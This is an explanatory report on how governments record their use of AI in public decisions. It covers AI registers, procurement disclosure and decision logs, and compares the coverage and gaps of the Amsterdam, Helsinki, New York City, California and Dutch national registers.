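# Tracking where AI systems have influenced public-sector decisions: registers, procurement disclosure and decision logs

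## How AI enters public decisions and what can record it

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to help decide who receives a benefit or a visa, which school a child is assigned to, and which cases to inspect. Of the 36 countries in a survey by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich states, 35 use AI in at least one area of government. Only three require agencies to list those uses in a central repository, and another ten have a repository that agencies can add to voluntarily. Das and Guha (2026) cite these figures in *A Global Comparison of Schemas, Transparency, and Interoperability in Public-Sector AI Registers* as evidence that governments deploy AI faster than they build ways to document it.

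"AI" here loosely covers statistical models that learned from past cases and chatbots that write text, and many official lists also include software that simply follows written rules. That is why the field still uses the older word "algorithm", which is sensible because a badly written rule can treat as many people unfairly as a badly trained model.

Demand for public records of AI use in government decisions grew out of scandals in which the software's role became known late. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of childcare-benefit fraud. Australia's "Robodebt" scheme demanded repayments from welfare recipients based on averaged income figures, and an unemployment system in Michigan accused tens of thousands of residents of fraud, mostly wrongly.

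### Where AI sits in a decision

Sometimes the system decides alone. In Chile, an algorithm in the education ministry's admission system assigns pupils to schools. In Spain, electricity companies have used a government program called BOSCO to decide whether a vulnerable customer qualifies for a discount. Both examples come from *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector* (Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena, 2024).

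More often, the system's output goes to a person who makes the decision. The system may score or rank cases, as when a judge sees a risk score before deciding whether to release a defendant. Or it may choose which cases get scrutiny. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews* (2026), the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) is testing a model that selects claims for review from Universal Credit, the main working-age benefit. The department says staff will make every decision. The same software can both score and select cases. The difference is in what the official sees, because a caseworker who receives the selected claims may never see the scores used to select them.

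AI can also summarise the evidence. The Home Office, the British interior ministry, uses a tool built on OpenAI's GPT-4o to condense asylum interview transcripts that can run to 50 pages or more. AI can draft text too, such as the letter refusing a claim. The claimant has to answer the reasons in that letter on appeal, and an official who edits an AI draft may end up signing reasons that played no part in the decision.

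Cobbe, Lee and Singh (2021), in *Reviewable Automated Decision-Making*, count a decision as automated whether software makes it or only provides information that a person relies on. The strictest rules in European data protection law, however, apply to decisions based solely on automated processing, so a single human step can take a decision outside them.

### How much a human signature changes

Legislators rely heavily on that human step. Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, compared 41 laws, guidance documents and manuals that call for it with research on how people work with algorithms. Green concluded that the vast majority of that research suggests people cannot reliably provide the oversight these policies expect. Green also argues that the policies do harm, because the signature makes a faulty tool look safe and shifts the blame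 to the junior official who signed.

The usual explanation is automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output and discount information that contradicts it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes evidence of it in AI-assisted decisions, including medical diagnosis, and notes that its size seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable the user is for the result. The evidence is mixed, though, and *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020) contrasts automation bias with algorithm aversion, in which people ignore advice they would do well to follow. Finding out whether a given official followed or ignored the score therefore requires looking at the cases.

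An AI system can have a large influence on public decisions even when no official defers to it. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 benefit claims, and 5% of the claims in each contain a mistake. A model sends 400 claims from one district for review and 100 from the other, and within each district it picks no better than chance. Officials then check every selected claim perfectly, so no individual decision is wrong. They will still find about 20 mistakes in the first district and 5 in the second, and the first will look four times as dishonest.

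A summary influences decisions differently, by omitting a fact that mattered, even when the official carefully weighs everything on the page. The Home Office has tested its tool for this, and the results in its *Evaluation of AI trials in the asylum decision making process* (2025) look reassuring at first. Officials with summaries reviewed transcripts 23 minutes faster per case, a saving of about a third. A similar share of decisions passed a quality check with and without the tool, and none of the officials interviewed thought the summary had influenced them.

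There are reasons to discount this. Specialists had read every summary beforehand and withdrawn the 9% that were inaccurate or incomplete, so officials in the pilot worked only with screened text. Officials who saved a third of their reading time probably also read something less closely, although some described the summary as a refresher on a case they already knew. In a briefing it led, *AI in Asylum Decisions*, the British digital-rights campaign Open Rights Group objects that caseworkers have no duty to check the summary against the transcript. More recently, Illingworth (2026) reported in *The Home Office Is Using AI to Summarise Asylum Interviews* that 45 of the 203 summaries the department had checked, or 22%, had failed. The Home Office has not published the marking form, so outsiders cannot tell how many of those summaries had a wrong date and how many left out an account of torture.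 A newer model would probably make fewer such errors, but officials would still be reading a selection of the interview that they had not made themselves.

### One refused claim and three records of it

In an invented example, a woman claims help with her rent. Her address does not match an older record, so a risk model at the benefits office ranks her claim among those most likely to contain an error, which sends it for checking. An AI assistant condenses her forty pages of evidence into one page and leaves out a letter from her landlord that explains the mismatch. An official reads the summary, finds no explanation and refuses the claim without knowing about the letter.

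Three kinds of record could help her, or someone acting for her, find out what happened.

An **AI register** is a structured list, usually public, in which an authority describes the AI systems it uses. Some governments call it an algorithm register, and in the United States it is called an inventory. Each item is an *entry*, and the questions the authority must answer for every entry make up the *schema*. The claimant could learn from the register that the office uses a risk model and a summarising assistant, what each is for and who is responsible for it, but not what either did to her claim. Arriagada and Garrido (2024), in *Algorithmic Transparency in the Public Sector*, found that this limit applies to registers generally, since a reader can discover that an algorithm operates but seldom how it worked in a specific case. Entries also tend to give little detail about human review. Das,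 Vashistha and colleagues (2026), in *Palimpsestic Accountability in the US Federal AI Inventories*, report that US federal agencies often name who can review an output but rarely explain how that person weighs it against other evidence.

**Procurement disclosure** is the information about AI that a supplier or a buying authority must give when the authority buys a product or service. An outsider could use it to learn which company supplied the risk model, what testing the company promised and what the contract lets the office inspect. Responsibility also divides at this stage between the *provider*, the organisation that develops or supplies a system, and the *deployer*, the organisation that uses it. The assistant is harder to trace than the risk model. It may be an *off-the-shelf product*, commercial software that the vendor sells to many customers, and it may have arrived as a new button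 in a word processor that the benefits office bought years ago.

A **decision log** records, at the time, what a system received, produced and passed on in one case. An appeal judge could use it to see the claim's rank, the text of the summary, that the landlord's letter was missing and, if the log records it, whether the official ever opened the original. The full traceable chain of data, systems and people behind the refusal is its *decision provenance*.

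Of the three, the decision log comes closest to answering the claimant's question, but it is also the only one the public cannot browse, because it is full of personal data. Gutiérrez and Muñoz-Cadena distinguish disclosure that a government makes unprompted, such as a register, from disclosure that follows a request or a judge's order. Logs will nearly always be disclosed only on request or by court order, if at all. They can also change the behaviour they record. *Accountability Capture* (2025) warns that staff may reorient themselves around record-keeping and even learn to evade it. An official who knows that the log tracks clicks could open every document without reading it.

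How much an authority must record often depends on the stakes. A *high-impact use*, which EU law calls a *high-risk system*, can significantly affect people's rights, safety or access to services, and so carries extra duties. Deciding a rent claim would normally qualify. One common duty is an *impact assessment*, a written examination, normally done before deployment, of how the system could harm people and what the authority will do about it. Record-keeping gets harder when the office uses an *AI agent*, a system that chooses its own series of actions to carry out a task. An agent might search the claimant's files, message her for documents and write the summary in one run, and a useful log would have to record each action.

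### Coverage and completion

*Coverage* is the share of the systems in use that appear in a register. *Completion* is the share of the register's required questions that the authority has answered. A register can have high completion and still omit nearly all the systems in use.

Suppose a city uses 40 AI systems but lists only 4 in its register, answering all 15 of the register's questions about each.

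- Completion: 60 answers out of 60, or 100%.
- Coverage: 4 systems out of 40, or 10%.

The page has no blanks, but nine in ten of the city's systems are missing from it. A neighbouring city also uses 40 systems. It lists 36 of them but answers only 5 of the 15 questions for each, so its coverage is 90% and its completion is 180 out of 540, or 33%. The woman with the rent claim would still be better off there, even though the page looks careless, because the risk model probably appears on the list and she would know what to ask about.

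That comparison generously assumes that every system is equally likely to be missing. The reasons Arriagada and Garrido give for under-registration include the lack of any legal duty or penalty, commercial confidentiality, and fear of a public backlash. Fear of a backlash would tend to keep out the systems people most want to know about.

Anyone can calculate completion from the published file, but coverage requires a count of the systems in use, which outsiders do not have. They can build a rival list instead. Public Law Project, a British legal charity, keeps its own register, and its *Public law litigation in the automated state* reports that the register had 55 algorithmic tools in administrative decision-making as of 2025. The barristers' magazine Counsel notes that nine of the known tools were used in welfare administration in September 2025, and that the full extent of the DWP's use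 is not public. A rival list can prove that an official register has gaps, but not that the register is complete, because the rival list has gaps too.

Completion is also a flawed measure, because an authority can raise it by asking for less information. Das and Guha therefore distinguish a structural omission, where the schema has no field for a piece of information, from a reporting omission, where the field exists but the agency left it empty. Argentina's inventory had five of the 23 fields they compared, and all five were filled in. The US inventory had 21 and averaged about 55% completion, yet a reader would learn more from it.

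### Who needs the records

*Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026) groups complaints about registers into problems of scope (what gets registered), information (what the authority discloses about each system) and effectiveness (whether registers achieve their goals). Effectiveness depends on who reads the registers. Arriagada and Garrido found that the readers so far are mostly officials and researchers, although the stated aim is to reach the public.

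People affected by a decision need to know before the appeal deadline that AI had a part in it. Since 2016, French law has required individual decisions based on algorithmic processing to carry an explicit notice of this. Asylum applicants in the UK get no such notice, according to Open Rights Group, and cannot see or correct the summary of their own interview. The AI tool that produces these summaries is also missing from the government's register, so applicants cannot learn about it there.

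A court needs a record of the particular case. Open Rights Group's *The use of Artificial Intelligence tools in asylum cases*, a legal opinion, starts from the rule that whoever decides an asylum claim must consider all the material facts. A judge applying a similar test to the rent claim would want to know whether the official had the landlord's letter, and only a log or the official's own memory could show that. Auditors and regulators need records of many cases, together with the paperwork from before the system went live, because the fault may lie in the purpose the office chose or the assumptions it made. Cobbe and colleagues make this argument for recording the whole process, but they caution that an authority can also hide things by publishing too much, or in a form its readers cannot use.

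Journalists, researchers and campaign groups mostly need a full list of systems that they can search and compare from year to year, since their work begins with learning that a system exists. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (2026), a study that worked with a Dutch-style algorithm register and its outside readers, recommends that governments design registers for these groups and for ombudsmen, who can act on an entry, as well as for the general public.

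Legislators need totals, such as those the Conservative MP Ben Spencer requested from the DWP in October 2026. He asked how many claims AI or machine-learning models had referred for investigation in each year since 2023, what proportion were upheld, and how the rates differed by protected characteristic, such as sex, race or disability. No register entry would hold those numbers, so the department would have to add them up from case records. The department replied that it does not use AI "to refer claims directly for fraud investigation" (UK Parliament, *Social Security Benefits*, 2026). Four weeks later, IBTimes UK reported that the department was testing a model to choose claims for review. Both statements can be true, because a review is a different step from a fraud investigation. An MP who could look up which step each tool served would have known to ask about reviews as well.

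## City and state registers: Amsterdam, Helsinki, New York City and California

On 28 September 2020 Amsterdam and Helsinki opened the world's first city AI registers. They worked with Saidot, a Finnish AI transparency company, and described every system under the same headings, including what it did and where, what data it was trained on, how staff had assessed it for bias and other risks, and how people used its output. They also named the department and person responsible and gave residents a way to send comments.

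Helsinki started with five entries, for the public library system and four chatbots. Amsterdam started with three, for automated parking control, software that sent residents' complaints about public spaces to the right department, and a model that estimated how likely people were to be illegally letting their homes to tourists. Aik van Eemeren, Amsterdam's head of public technology, promised that the register would eventually include all the city's algorithms, according to Strategic Finance's *Opening a Window on Government AI*.

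The Amsterdam and Helsinki registers grew slowly. In 2021 Cath and Jansen, in *Dutch Comfort*, counted only eight entries across the two. They also found that Amsterdam had removed two entries between January and August of that year without giving a reason. One described a trial of gait recognition to check whether people kept a metre and a half apart during the pandemic. Its page stayed online, but the register's homepage no longer linked to it. Amsterdam's entries now also appear in the Dutch national register.

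### The argument over the first registers

Within a month of the launch, the philosopher Luciano Floridi defended the project in *Artificial Intelligence as a Public Service*. He conceded that eight systems were not many, but thought a city could easily add more and other cities could copy the idea. The city network Eurocities later published a shared schema that built on the two registers. Floridi also liked that the entries were ordinary, because a list of parking and maintenance tools shows people what AI in a city mostly is. His boldest claim was that it does not matter whether anyone reads a register, because officials who know that someone may be watching will behave better anyway. Even so, he doubted that openness alone would earn trust, and wanted residents to have a say while a city was still planning a system.

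One weakness in the claim about watching is that these registers were voluntary, so an official who disliked being watched could leave a system out. Cath and Jansen argued that this was already happening. The registers covered what they called "largely uncontentious" municipal uses and omitted welfare and law enforcement, where algorithms had done the most harm. Campaigners had recently won a court case against a Dutch government system for detecting welfare fraud, and the state had disclosed very little about it. Cath and Jansen doubted that such a system would ever have appeared in a register.

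Cath and Jansen also criticized Amsterdam's register for listing only the systems the city itself ran. A resident could read about the city's parking-enforcement vehicles but not about the commercial scanning vehicles on the same streets, or about police trials of facial recognition in the places where the city was testing gait recognition. They called the enthusiasm for such registers "ethics theater" and argued that by the time a city registers a system, it has usually skipped the debate about whether to use one at all.

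"Uncontentious" was an accurate description of the 2021 entries other than the holiday-rental model, which it fit a little less well because that model estimated how likely people were to be breaking the law.

### Smart Check, a welfare-fraud model that Amsterdam did register

Amsterdam later registered the kind of system that Cath and Jansen expected cities to hide. Smart Check was a model that labelled applications for welfare benefits as worth investigating or not. The city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register has the machine-translated English title *Researchworthiness*.

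| Field | What Amsterdam entered |
|---|---|
| Category and status | "Impactful algorithms"; out of use |
| Begin date | Left empty |
| End date | September 2023 |
| Contact | A general e-mail address |
| Goal and impact | To help staff choose which applications to investigate, with fewer needless investigations and fewer unlawful payments; a pilot from April to July 2023 |
| Considerations | On almost all sensitive characteristics the model treats groups more equally than the existing practice, and it selects cases better than staff do |
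| Human intervention | One enforcement employee checks the label, another investigates, and an employee of a different department decides |
| Impact assessment | Three assessments named, with a link to one |
| Data | Citizen number, address, housing situation, earlier benefits, assets and income |
| Technical design | The text from "considerations" again |

A rejected applicant could learn a good deal from this entry, including which records the model drew on and that three different people should have handled the case after a flag. But the phrase "almost all" is a warning sign, because the city did not name the characteristics on which the model did worse. The technical design section does not describe the design, and the entry gives no error rate.

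The entry is also out of date. The city last edited it in September 2025, two years after the model's listed end date. In it, the city still describes the pilot in the present tense and promises to decide afterwards whether the new method is better for residents.

The Rainforest Journalism Fund reports that Amsterdam had in fact scrapped the system after a live pilot. The model had given biased results in testing and the city had revised it, but some biases remained in the pilot, including one against women. The Pulitzer Center adds that the city's own pilot found the system "still not fair and effective". Lighthouse Reports, MIT Technology Review and the Dutch newspaper Trouw obtained several versions of the model, and data on how it had judged real applicants, through a public records request.

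Cath and Jansen were therefore wrong about whether a welfare-fraud model could get into a register, at least in Amsterdam, which was probably a favourable case. Rotterdam told the reporters that it had never tested whether its welfare model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups, according to Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*, and the French social security agency said it had never audited its model for bias. But Cath and Jansen were right to doubt that registration would amount to accountability. In late 2025 the register described the bias test that went well but not the one that went badly. The entry did name the system and its impact assessments, which is most of what a person needs to write a records request.

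### New York City's task force without a list

New York City first considered a much more ambitious measure than a register. In August 2017 the council member James Vacca, who had been unable to answer constituents' questions about algorithmic decisions, introduced a bill to make agencies publish the source code of systems that targeted services, imposed penalties or guided policing. By December the council had replaced that requirement with a task force, and the bill became law in January 2018 without the mayor's signature. *Confronting Black Boxes* (Richardson, 2019), a report by critics of the process, gives a detailed history.

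The task force had 18 months to recommend, among other things, how the city should inform the public about its automated systems, but it could not get a list of those systems. Members confirmed this at a public forum on 30 April 2019, almost a year after the mayor appointed them, according to the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project (2019), a New York privacy group. A news story reposted by Low (2019) reports that the mayor's officials, who chaired the task force, said compiling a list would be too exhaustive.

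Part of the difficulty was legal, because the founding law did not oblige agencies to disclose anything that would reveal proprietary information, interfere with police operations or compromise public safety (New York City Automated Decision Systems Task Force, 2019). Members were also still arguing about what counted as an automated decision system, which made it hard to demand a list of them. Yet the police department, the children's services agency and the education department, which ran such systems, all had seats on the task force. The AI Now Institute, a research centre at New York University, made more progress from outside, publishing its own chart of known uses in the city in April 2019.

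Mayor Bill de Blasio responded to the final report in November 2019 by creating the post of algorithms management and policy officer. Richardson dismissed the post as a way for City Hall to look as if it had acted, according to Nextgov's *New York Just Set a ‘Dangerous Precedent’ on Algorithms, Experts Warn* (2019). The next mayor, Eric Adams, cut the post in 2022 and gave its duties to a new Office of Technology and Innovation.

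### What New York agencies now report

The list finally came through annual reporting, first under a 2019 executive order and then under Local Law 35 of 2022, which the city's latest report dates to 2021. Agencies must report every algorithmic tool they used at least once in the previous year. A tool qualifies if it meets three criteria:

- It uses machine learning, AI, predictive analytics or a similar method.
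- It makes decisions about policies and their implementation, or assists in making them.
- Those decisions materially affect the public's rights, liberties, benefits, safety or interests.

The New York City Office of Technology & Innovation's *Agency Compliance Reporting of Algorithmic Tools* (March 2026) covers 2025 and gives totals for four years.

| Year | Tools reported | Agencies reporting at least one |
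|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 31 | 11 |
| 2023 | 46 | 14 |
| 2024 | 55 | 13 |
| 2025 | 86 | 19 |

The 56% rise in the last year is hard to interpret. Agencies surely adopted more AI in 2025, but the office also asked more agencies to report, and 58 took part for 2025 compared with 45 for 2023. Some agencies also seem to interpret the criteria broadly. Route Fifty's *How NYC government is using AI* (2026) highlights an entry in the latest list for a free version of Google's Gemini, which the environmental department used once to draw an icon for its noise-complaint app. That use seems unlikely to have affected anyone's rights.

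Thirty-nine of the 58 agencies reported no tools, among them the Department of Probation and the Housing Authority. Those reports may be accurate, but the office describes its role as guiding agencies and preparing their material for publication, which would not catch an agency that had overlooked a tool or chosen not to report one. When the city published its first list, the Surveillance Technology Oversight Project named several missing systems in a New York Daily News opinion article, including the speech recognition on the city's 311 helpline and software used in juvenile justice to set a child's level of supervision.

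Until 2023, New York City's reports gave both the number of tools that agencies had identified and the number they had reported, which would have helped outsiders judge how complete the reports were. At a hearing in October 2024, Jennifer Gutiérrez, who chaired the council's technology committee, asked why the city had stopped publishing the first figure. Alex Foard, testifying for the city, attributed the change to the move from the executive order to the new law, according to the transcript by citymeetings.nyc (2024). Foard also told her that compliance had been 100% in all four years. That figure seems to be the share of agencies that replied, so any number of tools could still be missing.

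The more useful entries in New York City's register explain how a tool is used. For example, the city's children's services agency handles about 50,000 investigations a year, and its quality-assurance unit can review about 3,000. A model ranks open cases by the likelihood that a child will be physically or sexually abused, as shown by a substantiated allegation within 24 months, and the unit reviews the highest-ranked cases. The agency says that neither the reviewers nor the investigators see the scores, and that it trained the model on about 815,000 records from 2012 to 2022.

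However, entries like this have no heading for error rates or bias tests. City & State's *New York City will try (again) to regulate AI* (2025) reports that a tool of this kind at the agency has drawn criticism for using neighbourhood and family size, which track poverty. The entry describes the inputs only as the agency's administrative data on past and current child-welfare involvement, so a reader cannot tell whether the model, which the agency retrained in 2025, still uses either variable.

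In November 2025 the council unanimously passed three bills, together called the GUARD Act, to create an Office of Algorithmic Accountability. The office would assess AI tools before agencies deploy them and publish a list of those it had assessed, according to the New York City Council (2025). It would also take over Local Law 35 reporting, so the council could compare the agencies' list with the office's own. Adams's office did not respond when City & State asked whether he would sign the bills. The Office of Technology and Innovation still produced the March 2026 report.

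### California's empty inventory

California's law is narrower than New York's but, as written, much stricter. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 302* (2023) requires the state's Department of Technology to compile an inventory of every high-risk automated decision system that state agencies use, develop, buy or propose. A system is high-risk if it assists or replaces human decisions that have a legal or similarly significant effect, for example on housing, education, employment, credit, health care or criminal justice. The courts, the legislature and the University of California are exempt, and the law does not cover local governments.

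In January 2025 the California Department of Technology delivered its first report, *High-Risk Automated Decision System* (2025). The department had surveyed 204 agencies, of which 198 responded and none reported a high-risk system.

California's corrections and employment departments both answered that they used nothing high-risk, which was plainly wrong. The corrections department had for years been scoring prisoners with COMPAS, a commercial assessment tool. The employment department had used fraud scores from Thomson Reuters when it paused unemployment benefits for 1.1 million people over Christmas and New Year in 2020. A state analysis later confirmed that about 600,000 of those claims were legitimate.

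CalMatters (2025), a non-profit news site, asked how this could happen. Jonathan Porat, the state's chief technology officer, replied that interpreting the law was up to the agencies and that he knew only "what they report back up to us". The employment department refused to say whether it still used the fraud scores, saying the information might help criminals. Two researchers, Victoria Copeland and Stevie Glaberson, then requested the underlying records. They write in CalMatters' *California's AI transparency law for state government use was destined to fail* (2026) that they received one spreadsheet, which listed "no" for every agency in the column for whether it used such a system.

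In June 2026, the California Department of Technology's *High-Risk Automated Decision System Inventory* (2026) corrected the earlier account. Four agencies acknowledged six systems in use, one in development and one that had been tried and dropped.

- **Corrections:** COMPAS, a second score that predicts re-arrest, and a system that recommends sanctions for parole violations and whether to discharge people from parole.
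- **California State University:** the exam-monitoring program Proctorio and Turnitin's detector of AI-written essays, plus the abandoned trial of a chatbot for screening job applications.
- **Employment:** the Thomson Reuters fraud scores.
- **Cannabis control:** an image checker, still in development, for packaging that might appeal to children.

Few of these were new. Corrections had used COMPAS for at least a decade, as KPBS's *California admits using high-risk AI* (2026) pointed out.

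The second report is much better than the first. In it, the corrections department describes a re-arrest score that runs from 1 to 5. The department states that it excludes anyone who scores 5 from its community re-entry programmes and puts them under "High Control" supervision on parole. No official appears to have discretion over the exclusion. The department also states that it cannot change an automated score, so a prisoner who thinks the score is wrong must appeal to the county that supplied the criminal record. A year earlier, the department had told the state that it had no high-risk systems. The employment department, which had kept its fraud detection secret, now names the vendor and describes how the tool sorts claims into high, medium and low risk.

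The Department of Technology credits the longer list to closer checking, including meetings with agencies, but its account of the method suggests a more limited check. Staff interviewed the agencies that had reported a high-risk system, to confirm that it belonged on the list. Six agencies then withdrew seven systems. Most of the withdrawals look reasonable, such as a cybersecurity tool and a camera network with its AI features switched off. But the report describes no similar interviews with agencies that answered "no", although they could submit late additions. An agency could therefore avoid an interview by reporting no high-risk systems.

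The list may also be narrower because staff asked in interviews whether a system gave a simplified output for immediate use or a more complex one that fed into a longer review. The law defines automated decision systems by their "simplified output", such as a score, a classification or a recommendation. An assistant that condenses a case file into a page of prose could fall outside that definition, even if the official reads nothing else. This may be why the inventory has no entry for Poppy, the state's AI assistant for drafting and policy research, which was due to go to departments statewide in July 2026.

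Copeland and Glaberson list other omissions that are harder to explain, including an assessment system that has led to cuts in home care for disabled Californians and a model that predicts the risk level of patients in Medi-Cal, the state's health programme for people on low incomes. They conclude that the law was a failed experiment, and that registering such systems mainly helps to entrench them. That seems too harsh, given what happened in California. The state's false report of zero was public, so reporters could check it against systems they already knew about, and the state withdrew it within 18 months. But Copeland and Glaberson are right that the law has no penalty for a wrong answer and no procedure for finding one. CalMatters is now compiling its own inventory, which includes the local agencies that the law leaves out.

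## The Dutch national algorithm register

Amsterdam's Smart Check entry appeared in the Dutch Algorithm Register, a national website where any public body can describe the algorithms it uses. The register grew out of the childcare benefits scandal. For years the Dutch tax authority treated parents who had made small administrative errors as fraudsters and demanded back all the childcare benefit they had received, often tens of thousands of euros. A risk model helped choose which applications officials checked, partly based on whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. The parents had no way of knowing that a model had selected them.

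The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021. In the same parliamentary session, Jesse Klaver, then leader of the GreenLeft party, put forward a motion that the interior ministry gives as one reason for the register (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025). The register opened in December 2022 with 109 algorithms, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico-algoritmes* (2024).

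No law obliges public bodies to use the register. The cabinet promised a legal duty in 2022, but in February 2026 the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, complained in its *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* that there still wasn't one. Eddie van Marum, the state secretary responsible, had told parliament in September 2025 that the time was not yet right for one. Van Marum argued that ministries had already agreed deadlines and that the government was turning its guidance on responsible algorithm use into a standard that independent auditors could check. But that standard was still in development, and until it exists, a public body that registers nothing breaks no rule.

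### What an entry contains and which algorithms belong

Entries follow a common schema, the publication standard, which had reached version 1.0 by spring 2026. It covers general information, responsible use (the purpose, the human role, the legal basis and any impact assessment) and how the algorithm works. The authority also assigns each algorithm to one of four categories from the interior ministry's guidance, which the health ministry (Ministerie van VWS) set out in a letter to parliament. The counts below come from the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026).

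| Category | Which algorithms | Entries on 5 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| A | High-risk AI systems, as the EU's AI Act defines them | 41 |
| B | "Impactful" algorithms, which affect the people concerned | 653 |
| C | Other algorithms that an authority chooses to publish, for example to demystify its work | 757 |
| D | Exempt algorithms | No figure |

The health ministry classified a selection model for renewing health professionals' registrations as category B and a model that ranks documents for freedom-of-information requests as category C. More than half of the register's entries are in category C, which authorities publish as an extra.

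Because authorities classify their own algorithms, the labels can look odd. Among ten entries that authorities edited in April 2026, the owner of a tool for spotting satellite interference labels it "impactful", while the owner of software that writes the record of an objections committee's hearings labels it "other". People go before such a committee to contest a decision, so a mistake in that record could harm them fairly directly.

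The impact assessment field is empty in seven of the ten entries, including the entry for the only high-risk system in the group, a tool that recommends job candidates to recruiters. Readers cannot tell whether nobody made an assessment or nobody entered it. When the Algoritmeregister team surveyed the register's users, the resulting list of improvements began with reducing the number of empty and badly completed fields.

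### How much of the government is in it

| Date | Entries |
|---|---|
| December 2022 | 109 |
| February 2024 | 291 |
| January 2025 | 675 |
| July 2025 | 1,034 |
| December 2025 | 1,306 |
| 5 June 2026 | 1,450 |

The register grew by 40% in the eleven months to June 2026. Authorities added about 54 entries a month from August to December 2025, with a peak of 81 in December, and about 27 a month from January to May 2026. Ministries had promised to register their high-risk systems by the end of 2025, so the deadline probably contributed to the faster growth before January, although the monthly totals do not separate ministries from municipalities.

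The number of participating organisations rose from 471 to 513 over the same period, but an organisation can join without publishing anything. Of the 342 municipalities on the dashboard's list, 148 (43%) have no entry. Some of these are villages that may use few algorithms of their own, but Maastricht, Zwolle and Dordrecht also have no entry, although all three had joined. Amsterdam, Utrecht, The Hague and Rotterdam together have 185 entries. Only two of the 25 regional public health services had published anything.

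For central government, the share of AI systems in the register is a better measure than the number of participants. In 2024, 70 government organisations reported 433 AI systems to the Netherlands Court of Audit, which examines how the state spends its money. Only 5% of the systems, about 22, were in the register, so an outsider could not have looked up the other 411 or so.

Most of that gap broke no rule, and much of it was within the guidance as well, since the guidance gives priority to categories A and B. A plan that Ministerie van Economische Zaken (2025), the economic affairs ministry, sent to parliament gives a sense of how much drops out:

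- The competition regulator had about 50 algorithms, all in categories C and D. It had published two and planned to add 10 to 20 more by choice.
- The national statistics office had none that it needed to register, because none was high-risk and none directly affected people.
- The enterprise agency found 38 in a recent search and published nine.

These explanations are plausible, but the same rule lets an authority decide privately that its algorithm affects nobody.

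The most useful later count is the ministries' own inventory for the AI Act, which identified 370 algorithms. Ministries and their agencies had 199 entries in the register on 11 July 2025 and 232 on 21 November, according to Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, which took the figures from the non-profit Algorithm Audit. At least 138 of the 370 were therefore missing in November. The real number is probably higher, because the register also accepts simple rule-based software, so some of the 232 entries may describe algorithms that the inventory left out. These figures don't show that coverage rose from 5% to 63% in a year, because the Court of Audit checked whether particular systems were in the register, while the newer comparison uses only totals.

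The Open State Foundation, a Dutch transparency group, gave a much lower estimate in December 2024. Its *Algoritmetransparantie 5 sterrenmodel samenvatting* (2024) estimated that the register contained 2% of the government's impactful algorithms. The register had roughly 675 entries at the time, so if all of them were impactful, the estimate implies a total of about 34,000. That is hard to reconcile with the ministries' 370 unless most of the total is local software, with hundreds of municipalities each running their own copy of similar products. Even if the total is far too high, the register would still be missing most of the algorithms it was built to show.

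Van Marum has asked the central government's audit service to check the quality and completeness of the entries. An auditor with access to the authorities' files could replace these rough comparisons with an actual coverage figure.

### What registering does inside an authority

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* cites Nieuwenhuizen's study *Algorithm Registers* (*Information Polity*, 2025), among other research, for the finding that registers either disclose too little to be useful or are too technical for citizens to understand. Nieuwenhuizen's study also found a benefit that the public doesn't see. Having to fill in an entry made civil servants examine their own systems, identify the risks and check that someone had dealt with them. Nieuwenhuizen called this a "disciplinary effect" and the register a "meaningful box-ticking exercise".

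The register's form includes a question about who can overrule the algorithm, so someone in the office has to find out. This resembles Floridi's claim that officials behave better when someone might be watching, but it does not depend on anyone watching.

The Dutch tax authority uses more than a hundred models to select cases, such as tax returns to check more closely. The data protection authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, examined these models in 2025 as part of the stricter supervision that followed the childcare scandal. For many of the selection criteria, staff had relied on general experience or had not recorded their reasons. For some models, nobody knew whether a human took part. Only a small share of the models had been through a privacy assessment. Register entries cover similar points, but by 2025 the tax authority had identified 84 impactful algorithms and published only 35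 entries.

The gaps may have been mostly in the models it had not yet registered, or staff may be able to complete the form without settling the questions behind it. Either way, it took a regulator with legal powers to expose the problem.

One remedy would be to make the assessments themselves compulsory. The government recommends that authorities carry out a human rights impact assessment but does not require it. Van Marum promised to tell parliament by the end of 2026 whether it would become compulsory for certain types of algorithm. A requirement alone may not achieve much, because an evaluation that the government sent to parliament in July 2026 found that existing assessments vary greatly in depth.

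### What one entry left out about a welfare tool

*Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* tested how much outsiders could learn from a single register entry. The researchers, at Delft University of Technology, worked with a Dutch city that they call De Gemeente, whose register listed 18 systems in use. They chose Avola, a tool that caseworkers consult when deciding whether someone qualifies for welfare. Avola applies written rules rather than learning from past cases. Developers turn the rules into software, and legal experts then check the result.

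The study had eight participants: four city employees, two researchers from the municipal ombudsman, which mediates between residents and the city, and one person each from Open State and the European Center for Not-for-profit Law. The study team interviewed the city employees, then used the interviews, the register entry and internal documents to draft a map of the people, documents and offices around Avola. Six of the eight participants later annotated the map in three-hour workshops, adding what was missing and marking what they could not explain. The team combined the results and used a method from industrial safety engineering to work out how the arrangement could fail.

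The entry was fairly full by the standards of the national register. It covered Avola's data sources, the laws behind it, the caseworker's final say and how to complain. For the privacy and fundamental rights assessments, it recorded only a "yes" to show that the city had carried them out. Participants wanted to know who had taken part in those assessments, when, and whether they still applied to the current version of the software. One pointed out that the entry could not show the conditions caseworkers decide under. A caseworker who disagrees with Avola might be short of time and have to justify the disagreement in writing to quality-control staff. An ombudsman's researcher said the register gave "the illusion of explanatory power", and was more interested in what happens to the resident than in how the system works.

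The city let the researchers read the fundamental rights assessment. They found no evidence of a rights violation in it, but very little about accuracy. Asked on the form how it measures errors, the city answered that errors do happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. If the city also handles complaints one at a time, a mistake in how the software applies one rule would look like a series of unrelated errors by caseworkers. A resident who obtained the full assessment through a freedom-of-information request could still have no evidence to take to court.

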